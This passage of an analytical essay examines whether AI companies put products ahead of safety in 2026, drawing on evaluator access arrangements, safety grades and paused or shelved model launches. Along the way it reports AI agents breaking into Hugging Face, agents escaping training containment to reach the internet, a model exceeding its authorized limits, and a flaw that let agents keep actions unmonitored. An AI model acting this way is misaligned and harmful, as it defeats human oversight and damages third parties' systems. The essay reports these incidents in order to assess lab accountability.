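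Courts can hear from people who would never have volunteered to speak, and can order companies to produce documents that confidentiality agreements keep from the public. Sutskever left OpenAI with a friendly post but later testified in Musk's lawsuit about Altman's conduct. Still, each side chooses witnesses it expects to help its case, and lawyers ask about the issues in dispute. Musk's case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the testimony is not a balanced sample of staff views on safety.

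Outside investigators could choose which employees to interview. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors would learn more by picking employees at random than by interviewing people suggested by management or waiting for complaints. They would also need employees to talk freely, which may be difficult at OpenAI after the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

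## What outside evidence shows about safety work and release dates

If a developer puts products ahead of safety, there should be evidence of it beyond resignation letters. Outsiders can look at how it divides staff and chips between the two, how much it lets independent testers see, how graders rate it on safety, and whether it ever holds back a product. Holding back a product is the hardest of these to fake because it costs money.

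### Staff, compute and papers

Frontier labs rarely publish figures on how much of their effort goes to safety, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the documented workweeks the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026. The increase came from new hires and people moving from other work. No other major research area gained as many workweeks.

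That figure measures growth, but the charge is about priority, which depends more on safety's share of the total work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety took 100 of 1,000 workweeks in January and 177 in September. If there are five other areas and none gained more than 77 workweeks, the September total is at most 1,462, so safety's share rose from 10 percent to at least 12. If safety had started with only 10 of the 1,000 workweeks, the same 77 percent growth would leave it with less than 2 percent. OpenAI's figure makes it likely that safety's share rose, but the share it started with matters more for judging priority.

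The growth also sped up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A company can deserve credit for responding to a disaster and still have given safety too little attention beforehand.

Workweeks are becoming a poorer measure of effort because AI agents now do part of the research. OpenAI said the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and one in ten used about ten times as much. A small team with many agents might get more done than a large team with few, so compute is the better measure. It is also what the superalignment team said it lacked. However, no frontier lab is known to publish what share of its compute goes to safety.

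According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. These are large moves, but calculating what share of staff they represent would require knowing how many people still work on capabilities.

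Outsiders can count a lab's published papers, but the count can be a very misleading measure of its safety work. If a lab writes 20 safety papers and 80 capabilities papers but keeps 60 of the capabilities papers secret, safety makes up 50 percent of its publications instead of 20 percent, even though the lab has done no more safety work. The count can also understate safety work if a company discourages its staff from publishing on the risks of AGI, as Kokotajlo said OpenAI did.

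### What outside testers get to see

METR complained in April 2025 that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3. Its access seems to have improved a good deal since. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called its evaluation of GPT-5 that summer "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading.

In June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards) and the model's unedited chain of thought. This access addressed two of the complaints from 2025, about tests on unfinished versions and tests on models that refuse to answer. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

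METR has sometimes been critical, even though an evaluator has reasons to be lenient when it needs a company's permission to publish and its goodwill to be invited back. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from AI doing AI research were under control, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Among other things, it objected that a survey of model use had a small sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic continued to work with METR after the review.

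The number of such reviews is an uncertain guide to how open a lab is. METR lists six reviews or evaluations of Anthropic's models and safety practices from January to early November 2026, two of OpenAI's, and none of Google DeepMind's, Meta's or xAI's. The list is incomplete because it omits METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and one long investigation can be worth more than several short ones.

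AI companies also tend to give outside investigators the least access where the findings could embarrass the company. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI limited the Hugging Face inquiry to the week of the attack, although its agents had been breaking into systems for two months. The investigators spent only a few days in OpenAI's offices but produced 91 pages, the fullest account of the incident at the time. OpenAI covered the full two months in its own report, but in less depth.

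### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei and then Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood became public a week later. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

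| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's summer pilot | OpenAI's agreements of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees with office space and company laptops | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, 21 July to 11 August | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
| What they can see | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Internal code and documents | Selected models, data and monitoring records, but not the internal Slack messages |
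| Whom they can talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them | Some technical staff | For Apollo, employees on an approved list; others only after telling OpenAI |
| What they can publish | Their own findings, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose independently | For Apollo, two reports, with limits on what it learned from staff |

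The terms for Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI's pilot was useful even under more restrictive terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two researchers found weaknesses including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received their full 61-page report and later told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The public got a summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.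 METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

The November agreements disappointed many safety researchers. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. Von Arx objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to people not on the list.

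Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had refused her another week of testing, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a document to publish that. It could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions.

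thezvi's larger objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They are mostly about the models, such as whether training encouraged them to work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Those may well be the most urgent technical questions. But an assessor could answer all of them and learn little about how OpenAI's leaders weigh a launch date against a warning.

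Balesni recalled seeing evaluators negotiate with OpenAI over access in the week he lost his job there, more than a month before the company announced the agreements. So although the announcement came on the day California sued OpenAI, the timing does little to show that the lawsuit prompted the agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the work supports its commitments under the September White House accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments.

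### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. It published its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index on 7 July and still featured that edition on its home page at the start of December.

Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They used public information and the companies' survey answers to judge six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+. 민 (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. No company got an A in any area.

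The index is useful for comparing what companies have promised and disclosed, but much less useful for finding out what they do in private. A company that writes a good policy and ignores it could outscore one that tests carefully and publishes little. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so the graders had less information about them. Mistral also complained that the framework did not suit a developer of models that anyone can download.

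An overall grade also covers matters unrelated to launch dates. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that Anthropic led in five of the six areas while the panel criticized its "questionable military engagements". Every company did badly on existential safety, but nobody has a solution to that problem, so a lab that spent half its budget on it might still fail.

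One of the index's findings bears more directly on the charge than the letters do. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or dropped "red lines", the levels of danger at which they had said they would stop development. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, accused companies of retreating from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards. The institute is not neutral, since it favours binding rules and its president, Max Tegmark, argues that voluntary promises are not enough. But readers can compare the old and new policies themselves, and Anthropic's change of February 2026 is plain from the text.

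The grades predate the Hugging Face breach and nearly everything the companies held back later in the year, so they can't show whether the companies have improved since.

### What the companies held back in 2026

If AI companies always put products first, they would not delay or withdraw them for safety. In 2026 they did so repeatedly.

| What the company held back | When | Before or after an incident? | What it cost | Did work on stronger models go on? |
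|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to a few trusted organizations | Early April | Before | Sales to everyone else | Yes, with Mythos 5 by June |
| OpenAI took down a model its staff were using | July | After problems in internal use | Slower work inside OpenAI | Other models remained in use |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | After the Hugging Face breach | Weeks of training | Yes, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
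| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | After incidents with its own agents | Part of its training | Yes, and METR's review of Opus 5.5 appeared in September |
| Meta delayed a Muse model | Disclosed in mid-September | Unclear | Unclear | No general pause |
| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | After a model got internet access in training | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
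| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September, for a planned October release | After bad results in internal tests | A flagship launch | Yes, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship | November to January | No incident caused it, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Smaller research continued |

In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it held up its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Path to Astra* and Axios. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety. But OpenAI could keep selling the models it had already released, and the pause ended before Astra's launch.

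TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the second pause to the 20 September training failure that Robinson cited. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, got out and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Engineers then fixed the flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that OpenAI barred internet access for training when it resumed. The repairs show that the pause had a practical purpose and that the systems where OpenAI had been training its most capable models had many flaws.

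GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest counterexample to the simple claim that AI labs put products ahead of safety, because OpenAI had planned to release the model but held it back after its own tests. The model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI later said it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

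Still, an agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product. A bank will not pay for software that enters systems it was told to leave alone, and OpenAI was already under investigation over one break-in. Safety and commercial interest both favored the cancellation, so it doesn't show which OpenAI would have chosen if they had conflicted. OpenAI was also selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after news of the cancellation. Whether Astra was the same model with better training or a different one, outsiders would learn a lot from seeing both models' scores on the tests that led to the cancellation.

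Anthropic's decision about Mythos in April is a cleaner test. The model worked, many customers would presumably have bought it, and the people most at risk were third parties whose systems it could help attackers break into. Anthropic held it back before anything had gone wrong. It could still earn money from the trusted organizations, and a reputation for having a model too powerful to release is useful advertising, but a company that cared only about sales would probably have sold it more widely.

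Anthropic's delay to pretraining also came without an incident, but earlier events had prompted it. By November the company had seen its own agents misbehave, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and that autumn's resignations. Amodei acknowledged that smaller experiments would make up for part of the lost time. He also said he would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January, a promise that will be easy to check.

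*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic's post of 31 August, describes a narrower pause that applied only to its riskier training environments, so other training could continue. The post also describes a halt to cyber evaluations by outside parties.

Meta's case is the weakest evidence. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta had by then reported an incident with one of its own agents, but it isn't clear whether that prompted the delay. Zuckerberg also had a reason to publicize the delay, since an example of Meta's restraint would support his argument against an industry-wide slowdown.

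In July, OpenAI took down a model that had caused trouble while staff were using it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes an employee known as roon, who found it encouraging that the company had withdrawn a "well loved system" even though doing so slowed the company down. thezvi agreed that this was good news, but thought it a bad sign that the decision was noteworthy.

Some restrictions from 2026 don't belong in the table because the US government asked for them, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would have done on their own. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, before a public launch on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

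### Withheld from customers, but not from staff

A company can use a model internally without selling it. OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents, so a model too unreliable to sell could still help its developer build the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks, according to Exame. For example, selling fewer models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

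By late November, Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions about future frontier models. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic told it that their unreleased models were better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything on sale, and harder to control. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the labs and no longer training more advanced ones. Keeping models inside the labs would look like restraint to customers but might hardly slow the race. Neither company had announced a general halt. On 22 November Pachocki argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them, and eight days later Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans. OpenAI could keep training while it made these proposals.

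### The money on the other side

The companies held these models back when they had more to gain from speed than ever. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News called the largest stock offering in history. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reports six weeks earlier had put it just above $40 billion, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Both were reported before OpenAI's planned stock offering. OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters.

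Companies of this size can afford a short delay. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year. Launching it six weeks late would cost about $1.2 billion, which is painful but less than 2 percent of what Anthropic raised on the stock market. The loss would be larger if a rival used those six weeks to win customers who never came back, or if the delay lasted a year. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that AI companies will accept moderate losses for safety, at least after a scare, but no pause has yet tested whether they would accept large ones.

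A stock offering can also encourage caution, because an incident just before the listing could ruin it and investors dislike lawsuits. Anthropic delayed its pretraining the same month it went public. The delay might have bothered investors who worried about falling behind, but it might also have relieved those who had read about Hugging Face.

### Records that would measure priority directly

The measures above are stand-ins for a few records that the companies keep and outsiders mostly can't see.

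| Record | What it would show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that each team requested and received | Whether safety teams lose out when chips are scarce | The developer |
| Planned and actual launch dates, with the reason for every change | How often a safety concern moved a date | The developer |
| Start and end of each test, and the version tested | Whether a launch date cut testing short | The developer and, for their own tests, outside evaluators |
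| Advice from safety reviewers and the leaders' decisions | How often leaders overruled a warning | The developer and its board |
| Internal use of models it has not released | Whether a withheld model still speeds up research | The developer |

Launch dates would be especially informative if they were published along with any refused requests for a delay. Outsiders hear about postponed launches because companies like to announce them, but they rarely hear about refusals. A developer that granted three requests in 2026 and refused thirty would have the same public record as one that received only three and granted them all.

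Evaluators might obtain some of this evidence. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose the limits they place on access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model, which makes it the planned assessment most relevant to the departing researchers' claim.

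A court could go further. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The departing researchers make the same charge, but Bonta's claim is still an allegation. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found.

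IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the state's complaint draws on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. An order to change how it tests its models would matter far more, and so would the emails and launch schedules that the state's lawyers can demand before a trial.
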